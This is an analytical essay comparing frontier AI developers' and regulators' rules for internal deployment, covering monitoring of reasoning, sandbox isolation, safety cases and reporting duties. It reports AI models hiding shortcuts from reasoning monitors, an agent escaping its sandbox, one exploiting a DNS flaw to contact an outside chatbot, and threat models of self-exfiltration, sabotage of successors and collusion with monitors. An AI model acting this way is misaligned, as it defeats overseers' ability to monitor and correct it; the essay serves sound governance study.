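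The other route depends on safeguards. The framework's example is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Dragan and Popa describe a training run that shows how easily a developer can damage this safeguard. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed many more shortcuts after the penalty than before. Google concludes that it should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

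That accident affects how much protection the TCL gives. If monitoring of reasoning is the main safeguard for high-risk internal use, its quality depends on decisions engineers made during training, a stage the framework exempts from deployment safeguards. An assessment at internal deployment would have to examine how Google trained the model as well as the monitor. The Argon safety report does at least distinguish action against users' accounts from "AI control", the practice of containing a model that may be working against its developer. This matches the framework's division between misuse and misalignment.

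### OpenAI's table of safeguards

OpenAI's table of duties covers three categories of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. All three require strong security for the model weights at High, but their rules for internal use differ.

In the weapons category, the High level requires nothing further for employees' use, much like Google's misuse rule. In cybersecurity, High requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. In self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

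OpenAI treats cybersecurity differently because it is concerned less about internet crime than about a model that can both hack and work alone for long periods. Such a model might bypass the company's sandboxes or monitoring, which "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks," because the rest of the framework depends on those systems. The model that escaped its sandbox in July 2026 to publish results on a public website is a small example of this risk.

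In the self-improvement row, a model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Nearly all of that effect comes from use inside OpenAI, yet the only specific duty is to protect the weights from theft. OpenAI says High is a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that by then the company must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. High self-improvement therefore works more as a deadline for preparation than as a limit on how employees use the model.

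Google and OpenAI have thus made nearly opposite choices. Google attaches internal deployment safeguards to ability in AI research but not to its cyber level, while OpenAI attaches them to cyber ability but not to High self-improvement. A model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking could need a safety case for high-risk use at Google and only secure weights at OpenAI. The reverse could hold for a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at research, unless Google also placed it at the stealth TCL. The thresholds don't match exactly, and OpenAI's High for self-improvement is probably easier to reach than Google's research CCLs, which would partly justify lighter duties. Even so, each company has identified a real route to harm inside the company and left the other's route partly uncovered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, welcomed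 OpenAI's attention to misalignment in internal deployment but objected that only the cyber category triggers the safeguards.

### How OpenAI would meet the cyber requirement

Before a covered deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and puts the results in a Capabilities Report. The framework covers some internal agents, so this testing sometimes happens before a release. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds that the model has reached the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report for the deployment. The report must identify each way severe harm could occur, match it to specific safeguards, give evidence of how well they work, and estimate the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions or stronger protections.

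OpenAI lists five claims it might use to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The model might be unable to carry out the necessary tasks on its own. It might reliably apply human values in unfamiliar situations, or reliably follow instructions that rule out the harm. Failing that, human and AI oversight might catch the harmful actions, or the system's design might prevent them.

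Some of these claims fit large-scale internal deployment poorly. A company wants to run an agent at scale because the agent can work on its own, so the company usually won't be able to make the first claim. The claim about instructions also looks hard to defend after the behaviour OpenAI reported from its long-running model in July 2026. The company would then have to base most of its argument on oversight and on limiting what the model can access. OpenAI doesn't say how strong the evidence for any of these claims must be. The commentary on the rewrite makes this criticism more broadly, arguing that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

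OpenAI may extend the misalignment duty beyond cybersecurity. Besides its three main categories, its framework has "Research Categories", which are abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet treat as thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions that causes severe harm without human direction. OpenAI's "potential response", which is not a firm duty, is to require a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in *any* category. A model with High self-improvement ability would then need evidence about misalignment too, which would largely close the gap in the table. OpenAI also says that, as its understanding matures, it will decide how autonomy should affect its governance, "including setting internal and external deployment safeguards milestones".

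Another Research Category, "Undermining Safeguards", covers deception, collusion with the models that oversee a system, and planting weaknesses in safeguard code. If OpenAI found any of these in a model that had already reached High or Critical in another area, it would require a stronger safeguards case. Google's stealth TCL covers a similar subject but triggers an assessment by itself. A deceptive model with only moderate skill in weapons, hacking and AI research would therefore come under Google's TCL but would not trigger this response at OpenAI.

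### OpenAI's Critical threshold

At the Critical level, OpenAI mostly drops its distinction between internal and external use, because it requires safeguards during development. Section 4.4 of the framework extends this requirement to a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. The safeguards must work against malicious people inside or outside the company and against the model itself. OpenAI is stricter here than Google, which considers its ordinary controls on staff sufficient at every misuse level.

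The table also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not yet made the planned update when it first suspected, in August 2026, that Astra had reached that level.

The thresholds are very high. For cybersecurity, a model might reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. For self-improvement, OpenAI has two indicators. It can look for the first, a superhuman research agent, in advance. The second appears only afterwards, when improvement equivalent to a model generation has taken a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace has lasted several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm the second indicator,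 a model would have been greatly speeding up the company's research for months, possibly with no internal-use duty beyond the security of its weights. Google's lower research CCL has the same timing problem, although OpenAI's forecasting rule and first indicator give it two chances to act earlier.

OpenAI's requirements therefore rise abruptly. Its table lists no specific requirements below High. At High, OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards in one category and only for large-scale internal use. At Critical, it requires safeguards for everything, including development. Google's requirements rise more gradually, because its TCL introduces assessments of internal use at a fairly modest level of ability, but Google has no counterpart to OpenAI's rule on development.

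### The case for a single ladder

The following case for extended levels is an inference from how the two frameworks work.

A model has the same dangerous abilities whether an employee or a customer is using it. If expert testers establish that it can build working attacks on hardened systems, that finding applies to both uses. Such tests can be expensive, especially when they involve laboratory studies or weeks of specialist work, so running them twice would be wasteful. OpenAI's testing method also suits internal use well, because it tests a version that almost never refuses, which may be closer to the helpful-only models that researchers use in house than to the public product.

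The same safeguards can also serve both internal and external use. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new protections because it can reuse those from earlier ones. When preparing Astra for release, it added monitors for misaligned behaviour similar to those it already ran on internal deployments. The monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. If one set of levels covers both uses, the developer can put the evidence on how well these monitors work into a single safeguards case that supports decisions about both internal use and release.

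A single governing body has a similar advantage. Approvers should know the capability test results when they decide on internal use, and how the model behaved during its weeks of internal use when they decide on release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a position to see both. OpenAI also lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. An employee who wants to know which duties apply to a model can therefore start from one finding and one table. Two bodies with separate tiers might reach different conclusions about the same model, and someone would have to decide which prevailed.

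These arguments are good, but they do not all require extended levels. A company with a separate internal tier could still use the same test results, monitors and committee. The extended level adds an automatic link between a model's capabilities and the duties for internal use. Once Google finds that a model has reached an AI research CCL, the duty to prepare a safety case for high-risk internal use applies without anyone first placing the model in a second category. A system that starts as an internal research tool and later becomes a product also stays at the same level, and the company only has to add the duties for its new users.

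The automatic connection works only if the company makes the finding early enough and the ladder has a level for the danger. Google still schedules much of its testing around releases. Most levels on both ladders describe what a model could do for an attacker, which is only part of what can go wrong inside a company. Google needed a new level for stealth because none of its existing levels covered it. It could add others, such as one for models that can tamper with their successors' training. Permissions, reduced safeguards and past incidents are harder to add as levels because they describe how a company uses a model and can change overnight while the model's abilities stay the same.

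## Creating a separate tier for internal use

A rule written for internal use from the start could set requirements based directly on a model's permissions, missing safeguards or past misbehaviour, which are hard to express as capability levels. But if a tier can't operate without the existing levels, it isn't really separate from them.

An internal tier would be truly separate if it had its own trigger, duties and approval step. The trigger would let a model enter the tier before anyone had found that it reached a capability level. The duties would go beyond those the company already applies to released models. The approval step would require somebody to agree before internal use begins, in a decision distinct from the decision to release, though the same committee could make both. No company or legislature has adopted this test, which is only a way to compare their texts.

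If a tier has no trigger of its own, its duties apply only after capability tests, which may come late. If it has no approval step, it mostly records internal use and does little to control it. Google's rule for high-risk internal deployment has an approval step and some duties of its own, but it is an extended level rather than a separate tier because it applies only to models that have already reached certain levels.

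### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI came closest to a separate tier in practice with the scheme it described on November 18, 2026, which divides safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

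In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models behind three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff and stops the job automatically.

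OpenAI gives three reasons for being strict at this stage. The models have not finished the safety training and reviews that precede a release. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And a training run involves huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually.

The isolation has failed once since OpenAI rebuilt it after the Hugging Face incident. On September 20, 2026, an agent working on a training task that involved search found a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable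 models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a much shorter limit at OpenAI, which halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule was already in force and covered this kind of alert, OpenAI missed the limit by a wide margin. OpenAI also has a central system, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The September case suggests that deciding to give the order can take far longer than carrying it out.

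The internal stage begins when employees start using a model for ordinary work outside the isolated environment, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk because the model's actions directly affect the systems the company runs on.

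Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily its monitors can follow what it is doing. It checks for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of employees' work with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. Once the model is in use, OpenAI monitors all of its activity, watching especially for attempts to send confidential data where it should not go. By default, employees who use Codex must also use Auto-Review, a feature that checks potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user.

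OpenAI also runs classifiers (automated filters that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons) in the same configuration for employees as for the public. This is stricter than Google's rule on misuse by staff and than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which does not require such filters when employees use models at the High level in biology. But the practice appears only in a description of OpenAI's current work, so OpenAI could drop it without amending the framework.

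Before external release, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests, runs automated attacks on the model, and publishes the results in a system card. It also has outside testers examine the most capable models. To inform the release decision, it reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal deployment. After release, it adds investigations that can connect suspicious behaviour across accounts.

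The internal stage has no capability threshold of its own. A model enters it because employees want to use the model outside isolation, and a mediocre model passes through the same gate as one that OpenAI has rated Critical. The advantage is that the safeguards do not depend on a rating that may arrive weeks later. But the stage does not specify how much stricter the safeguards should become as models grow more dangerous, so OpenAI still needs the High and Critical thresholds for that.

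The approval step is also somewhat loose. A review is required before each stage, but the Safety Advisory Group is permitted, not required, to examine the decisions at each stage. A full separate tier would specify who must approve internal use and what evidence they need.

### Safety documentation for training runs

The training guidelines that OpenAI published in September may supply some of the missing detail. They apply before employees begin ordinary work with a model. OpenAI wants documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, regardless of the model's capability level, so nobody has to establish first that the model is dangerous.

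The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Including investigations makes a model's record part of the argument about whether to continue training. Under the Preparedness Framework's capability levels, a sandbox escape might be useful evidence about a model's abilities, but it would not in itself move the model to a higher level.

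OpenAI doubts that it can make safety cases for training as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A model in training also changes while people are assessing it, unlike an aircraft whose design is settled. Requiring documentation before a run *continues* at least allows repeated checks, though OpenAI would have to decide how often a run needs them.

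If OpenAI codifies these early guidelines, training will have its own trigger and duties. OpenAI could then use the same documentation at the internal stage to show how the model behaved before employees received it.

### Three proposals from researchers

Researchers have mostly argued for better control of internal use without choosing between a separate tier and extended levels. Three groups writing in 2025 or 2026 identify similar dangers, but their proposals differ greatly in detail.

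Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published an early report on internal deployment in April 2025. The report warned that a misaligned system used in AI research could escape human control, and that a few people could gain great power without outsiders noticing. It ended with recommendations, presented as a first blueprint for governing internal deployment. In a later memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), the group recalls that it had identified autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses a developer can make of its own models.

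Either design fits Apollo's diagnosis. A company could write a rule about automated AI research into a capability level, as Google has done, or have such research trigger a separate tier. The concern about concentrated power is harder to address with a capability level. A model that faithfully does what its users want would pass every test for misalignment, and the danger would depend on who those users were and whether anyone could check them.

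In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney concentrate on security. They argue that current measures are probably insufficient to keep sophisticated attackers, including states, away from models that may be well ahead of anything on the market. They also describe three ways a future model could cause harm from inside a company: running unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers, leaking itself to the outside, or corrupting the development of its successors.

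They propose stronger security, AI-specific safety measures that government, universities and industry would develop together, and more government evaluations of internal systems. They want the industry to learn from nuclear and biological research, where strict rules apply to work inside a laboratory whether or not it leads to a product. This comparison supports the view that duties should apply before release. It does not settle the choice between a separate tier and extended safety levels, since laboratories can follow graded levels and still have strict rules for internal work.

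The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, has the most detailed proposal. Its guide to internal-use reporting by Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) sets a separate trigger, which covers any system that poses a higher risk than those the same developer has released to the public. The risk might be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out, such as training that leads it to reason in numerical vectors instead of human language.

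Unlike a fixed threshold, this trigger does not require a developer to decide in advance exactly how capable a dangerous model would be. It also covers a helpful-only version whose abilities are identical to those of the public product. But the threshold moves with what the company releases. Once a company has released a very dangerous model, it can use an equally dangerous one internally without bringing it into scope, provided that the internal model has the same safeguards. The guide's definition of internal use also includes released models with expanded access, but its three examples of how a system comes into scope do not include expanded access.

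For a system in scope, the developer has to write a safety case covering both harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative and misuse or theft of the model by an employee or contractor. For each threat, the developer examines means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities needed to cause harm, including the ability to act unnoticed. Motive is the inclination to cause harm. Opportunity depends on permissions, monitoring and other controls.

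| Threat | Evidence about means | Evidence about motive | Evidence about opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Tests of research, coding and covert reasoning | Staged temptations, records of cheating and other misbehaviour | Permissions, monitoring and attempts to defeat the controls |
| An insider misuses or steals it | Help the model gives beyond that of public models | Staff vetting and records of security violations | Access controls, number of people with access, logs |

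The authors expect arguments from means to weaken as models improve. Arguments from opportunity need regular tests by people trying to break the controls. The authors think motive will matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access will have the means and the opportunity. This is a sensible warning for companies that plan to rely on monitoring, but motive is the hardest of the three to measure, since models sometimes appear aligned in tests when they are not.

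OpenAI's framework already contains most of this argument in another form. Its claim that a model cannot carry out a harmful task is about means, its claims about values and obedience are about motive, and its claims about oversight and system design are about opportunity. A company could therefore create a separate internal tier without inventing a new kind of safety case. It would mainly have to collect the evidence earlier and for more models.

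Under Maheshwari and colleagues' guide, an increase in any of the three factors can require a new report from the developer, as can a serious and unforeseen incident. The developer has 14 days to submit it to the regulator. Small changes, such as one additional tool, do not bring a system into scope, so Maheshwari and colleagues also ask for a report every three months in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

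Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. A 14-day limit starting that day would have expired on March 10, so a regulator would have had the safety case four weeks before the public announcement. A quarterly report alone could have arrived after the announcement, depending on where February 24 fell in the reporting cycle.

The guide does not give the regulator or anyone else a veto. A developer could start using a model, submit its safety case two weeks later, and keep using the model while the regulator reads the case. The guide calls for the developer to argue that the model is safe, whereas an approval step would also require someone to accept that argument before work begins.

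Another weakness of the guide is its standard for acceptable risk, which is that internal deployment should not add meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. That comparison is reasonable for a malicious employee, who could use a rival's public model instead. It works badly for a misaligned model with access to the company's training systems, because a rival's product has no such access. Google avoids this problem by leaving rivals out of its assessment of AI research models.

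### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the same requirements for internal use. Companies must publish a framework that covers it, review safeguards before using a model extensively internally, and report every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

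The laws therefore address internal use separately and attach duties to it, whatever the model's capability level. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 training operations, and a company can usually determine whether a model meets it before knowing what the model can do. But the company decides whether to go ahead, and neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan it must follow, as Maheshwari and colleagues point out. A company could comply using either extended levels or a separate tier.

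Maheshwari and colleagues note that California also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and only 24 hours when someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. For internal models, this duty can supply information between quarterly reports, but only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed it.

The quarterly reports are confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could publish redacted versions instead of writing a separate report for the public. It also acknowledges that outsiders can hardly confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them. METR has since shown that such access is possible by examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint risk assessment.

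*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because California makes them publish their frameworks. This seems too optimistic. Readers can learn from a published framework what the company promised to do, but they would need the kind of access METR had to check whether the company's account of an unreleased model is accurate.

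The European Union's code of practice treats internal use mainly as part of a model's overall risk. Its definition of "use" includes use by the developer, and signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. They must protect against insider threats, which expressly include a model that steals its own weights or sabotages the company. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and explain in detail why they consider the model's risks acceptable.

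These European duties are more demanding in content than the American ones. A regulator would learn much of what matters about internal use from a description of how one model helps build or supervise another. But the code has no separate trigger for internal use, and companies that haven't signed it can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

### OpenAI's answer to the laws

OpenAI's response to these laws, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not create a separate tier for internal use. OpenAI sorts risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control into three tiers each, and uses the same tiers for internal and external deployment. (Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory.)

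The loss-of-control tiers are the most relevant to internal use. At Tier 1, a model can complete complicated tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations set up by testers. At Tier 2, it works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many forms of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. Tier 3 resembles the level for unmonitorable models that Google removed from its own framework in April.

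OpenAI calls most of these loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises mitigations appropriate to the model and its deployment but does not list safeguards for each tier, so an employee who learned that a model had reached Tier 2 could not tell from this document which restrictions now applied to their work.

Under the framework, a single decision that the remaining risk is acceptable allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development and internal use, and also to deploy it. OpenAI records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This requirement is useful for internal use because conditions there change often. For example, the reasons might assume that a model cannot alter its own monitoring, and a new permission could make that assumption false.

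For models under the European rules, OpenAI will also update its report if a change in the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk. Every six months, it will consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Giving a model extra permissions can therefore lead to a new assessment even if its abilities have not improved. However, only the report has to change, and the framework does not require new approval before an employee grants the permissions.

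The document's scope is narrower than California's wording suggests. The law gives circumvention of oversight as one example of the risks from internal use, whereas OpenAI says its framework covers some internal deployments with respect to that risk. Misuse by an employee would be another such risk. OpenAI addresses insider risks elsewhere in the document, through staff screening, monitoring for unusual activity and sandboxes with restricted internet access, but it presents these as security measures, not as conditions for deploying a model internally.

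OpenAI's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. That threshold is far below the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's own, older Preparedness Framework, so the company has to consider smaller disasters, which could include more internal failures.

The table compares these examples by the three marks. Its entries are inferences, since none of the texts describes itself in these terms.

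| Example | Own trigger | Own duties | Own approval before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal stage | Yes, work outside isolation | Yes, as current practice | Yes, but the approver's role is loose |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Yes, any frontier reinforcement learning run | Yes, once codified | Not yet settled |
| IAPS reporting guide | Yes, more risk than any released model | Yes | No |
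| California and New York | Yes, internal or extensive internal use | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | No | Some | No |
| Frontier Governance Framework | No, except for report updates | Few | No, one decision covers all uses |

### The case for separation

The best reason for a separate tier is that internal models can do different kinds of damage. An internal agent may have access to the developer's training systems, safety tests, model weights and security controls, none of which a customer's chatbot can normally access. Maheshwari and colleagues worry, for example, that a model could poison the training data or evaluations of the next generation, and that the harm could accumulate over several generations before anyone noticed. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a weapon does little to measure this danger.

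Employees can also do more with a model than customers can, because they may have access to a helpful-only version and know the company's defences. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and that the public probably would not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use it. A separate tier could require the company to establish who has access and who checks what they do, before it knows whether the model would be dangerous if outsiders used it.

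Theft is a weaker reason for separation. METR rightly observes that testing a model before its release does little to prevent theft. But a thief who can take the weights of an internal model can probably take those of a released one too. Maheshwari and colleagues think an internal model is likely to be no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. Both designs can address theft by requiring security measures as soon as the weights exist.

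Defenders of extended levels can reply that a company could add levels for the dangers particular to internal use, as Google did with its level for stealth. OpenAI's Critical threshold already requires protection against insiders and against the model itself. This reply works for dangers that arise from a model's abilities, but it works less well for a model that has average abilities and unusual permissions, or for a group of employees who use an obedient model without supervision.

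A separate tier could also apply earlier, from the start of internal use, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Internal periods seem to have become shorter since then, but a company may now never release a model that speeds up AI research, to keep it from competitors. If most of the company's tests are part of preparing a release, such a model might never undergo them.

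An extended level can also apply early if the company tests early, as OpenAI did with Astra, but this depended on OpenAI looking for the relevant ability in time. Under OpenAI's three-stage scheme, employees who want to use a model outside isolation have to put it through a review, which gives the company a reason to look for such abilities.

Separate duties would also be easier to find. An employee could look up the conditions for internal use without working out which parts of a release policy applied, and a California regulator could compare those conditions with the company's quarterly reports. This advantage depends partly on presentation. A well-written chapter on internal use in an existing framework might be just as easy to find, while a separate tier spread over several documents, as OpenAI's practices are now, would be no clearer than Google's levels.

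### The costs of a second tier

A separate tier would not have to double the testing, since most results on dangerous abilities apply to both internal and external use. Maheshwari and colleagues would let developers cite recent results instead of repeating expensive studies, and would expect a long report only after a large increase in capability or risk. When little has changed, developers could use a quarterly report mostly to reaffirm the previous safety case.

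A separate tier would still require some new tests. Studying how well the public version resists misleading requests from customers reveals little about what an agent will do with administrator permissions. The company would need to test the model with the tools and access that employees plan to give it, much as OpenAI does when it replays work with Codex. But an extended level that properly covered internal misalignment would require the same tests, so they are not extra work created by the separate tier.

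The same is true of monitoring. eWeek describes the overhead of OpenAI's new safeguards as substantial, and it would be under either design. The extra burden of a separate tier is mainly administrative, such as additional decisions, documents and disputes over which tier applies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* doesn't analyze the time and staff that reporting requires, and without such figures it is hard to say whether this burden would be trivial or would seriously slow a research team.

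Two chains of approval would cause more trouble than two sets of tests. The two committees might reach conflicting conclusions, and a team that disliked one committee's answer might try to reclassify its project so that it went to the other. Having one committee make both decisions would avoid most of these problems.

Even one committee could have too many decisions to make. Companies create many short-lived versions of their internal models, and researchers may change a model several times in a week. If each version needed approval, the committee would either delay a lot of harmless work or start approving requests without reading them properly. Maheshwari and colleagues address the same problem in reporting by letting one report on the riskiest of several similar models cover the others, provided that the developer explains why the argument extends to them. Similarly, the committee could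 approve a group of similar models up to a stated limit on their abilities and access, and reconsider only when a model exceeded that limit. The limit on abilities would in effect be a capability threshold inside the separate tier.

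## Anthropic's move from safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic's policy helps show how much a framework needs a full set of safety levels to cover internal use. The company introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023 and attached some internal-use duties to them, but in February 2026 it stopped defining future levels. It now addresses its internal models mainly by reporting on the risk they pose.

### Internal use under version 2.2

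Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect in May 2025 and was the last version built on AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each ASL combined a Security Standard with a Deployment Standard. Anthropic defined the Deployment Standard as measures for safe use by both customers and "internal users (i.e., our employees)".

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It had to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence, have testers attack them, fix any compromise quickly and monitor the system. The attack tests covered only "generally accessible systems". Anthropic could give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if it could show that "an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". For internal use, according to the policy's change log, these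 controls were "a combination of access controls and monitoring."

The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered theft by ordinary employees but not by "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that there were too few such insiders to change the risk much. It also argued that the main danger from a model doing AI research was sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

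Anthropic addressed sabotage through its thresholds for AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. The company would then have to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard and write an "affirmative case" identifying "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals". The case also had to explain how Anthropic had reduced these risks to acceptable levels, using evidence about the model's abilities, alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. This was in effect a safety case for internal use, since an automated researcher would work mostly inside the company.

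A model would reach the next threshold, AI R&D-5, if it caused two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate to happen in one. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35 times a year, multiplying 4.2 for growth in the computing power used to train leading models, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements after training. Two years of progress would therefore be an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000 times. For such a model, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, to protect against theft by states, and expected to need another affirmative case.

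Anthropic had to run a full assessment, whether or not it planned to release the model, whenever a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully assessed, or when six months of refinements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with gains from better methods. If Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". If it then could not apply the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it had to find interim measures that were just as strong. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

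Anthropic never determined that a model triggered the affirmative case. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. So when Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later, it was already comparing new models with an earlier one instead of with a fixed level.

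### Why Anthropic stopped defining levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

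Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the higher levels alone. It cited RAND, which judged its own highest security level, meant to protect against the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help once models became this dangerous, but they had moved slowly. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply with them, but thought this would undermine their purpose.

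GovAI reports that Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive is probably strongest for internal models, whose ratings outsiders cannot check. A separate internal tier would create the same incentive if its requirements depended on a capability threshold.

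These reasons justify some changes better than others. A company cannot easily protect its weights from the strongest state attackers by itself, but it can monitor its own agents, limit their access and write down why it thinks they are safe. These steps take time and computing power that a rival might not spend, but far less than security against those attackers would. The difficulty of meeting the higher levels is therefore a rather weak reason for dropping the affirmative case on misalignment.

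### What remains of the levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as its current policy on December 2. In this version, ASLs describe only protections that the company already has. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons or replace them with better ones. For future abilities, it now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make about safety.

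The policy still has thresholds, but they are no longer ranked as successive levels. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for automated research, and one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The misalignment threshold covers systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have at least a moderate ability to act independently and deceive people. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems "extensively used within major AI companies". A company can therefore include permissions and reliance in a threshold, which Google and OpenAI have not done in their capability levels.

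However, Anthropic promises little at this threshold. It will describe in its Risk Reports what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how much risk they pose. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as restricting models' internal access and reviewing the code they write, but says it cannot commit to such measures on its own.

Anthropic also separates its recommendations from its own plans at the automated research threshold. It recommends controls that would stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around an internal usage policy. These controls would address the danger of a few people using an obedient model without supervision, but they are only a recommendation. The company's own plans include keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or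 models.

Anthropic tracks many of these plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 Anthropic completed an automated system for attacking its own weapons filters, nearly three months early. It judged that it had met the goal by comparing the system's results with those of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

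### Which internal models the reports cover

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, Anthropic will include any internal model that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

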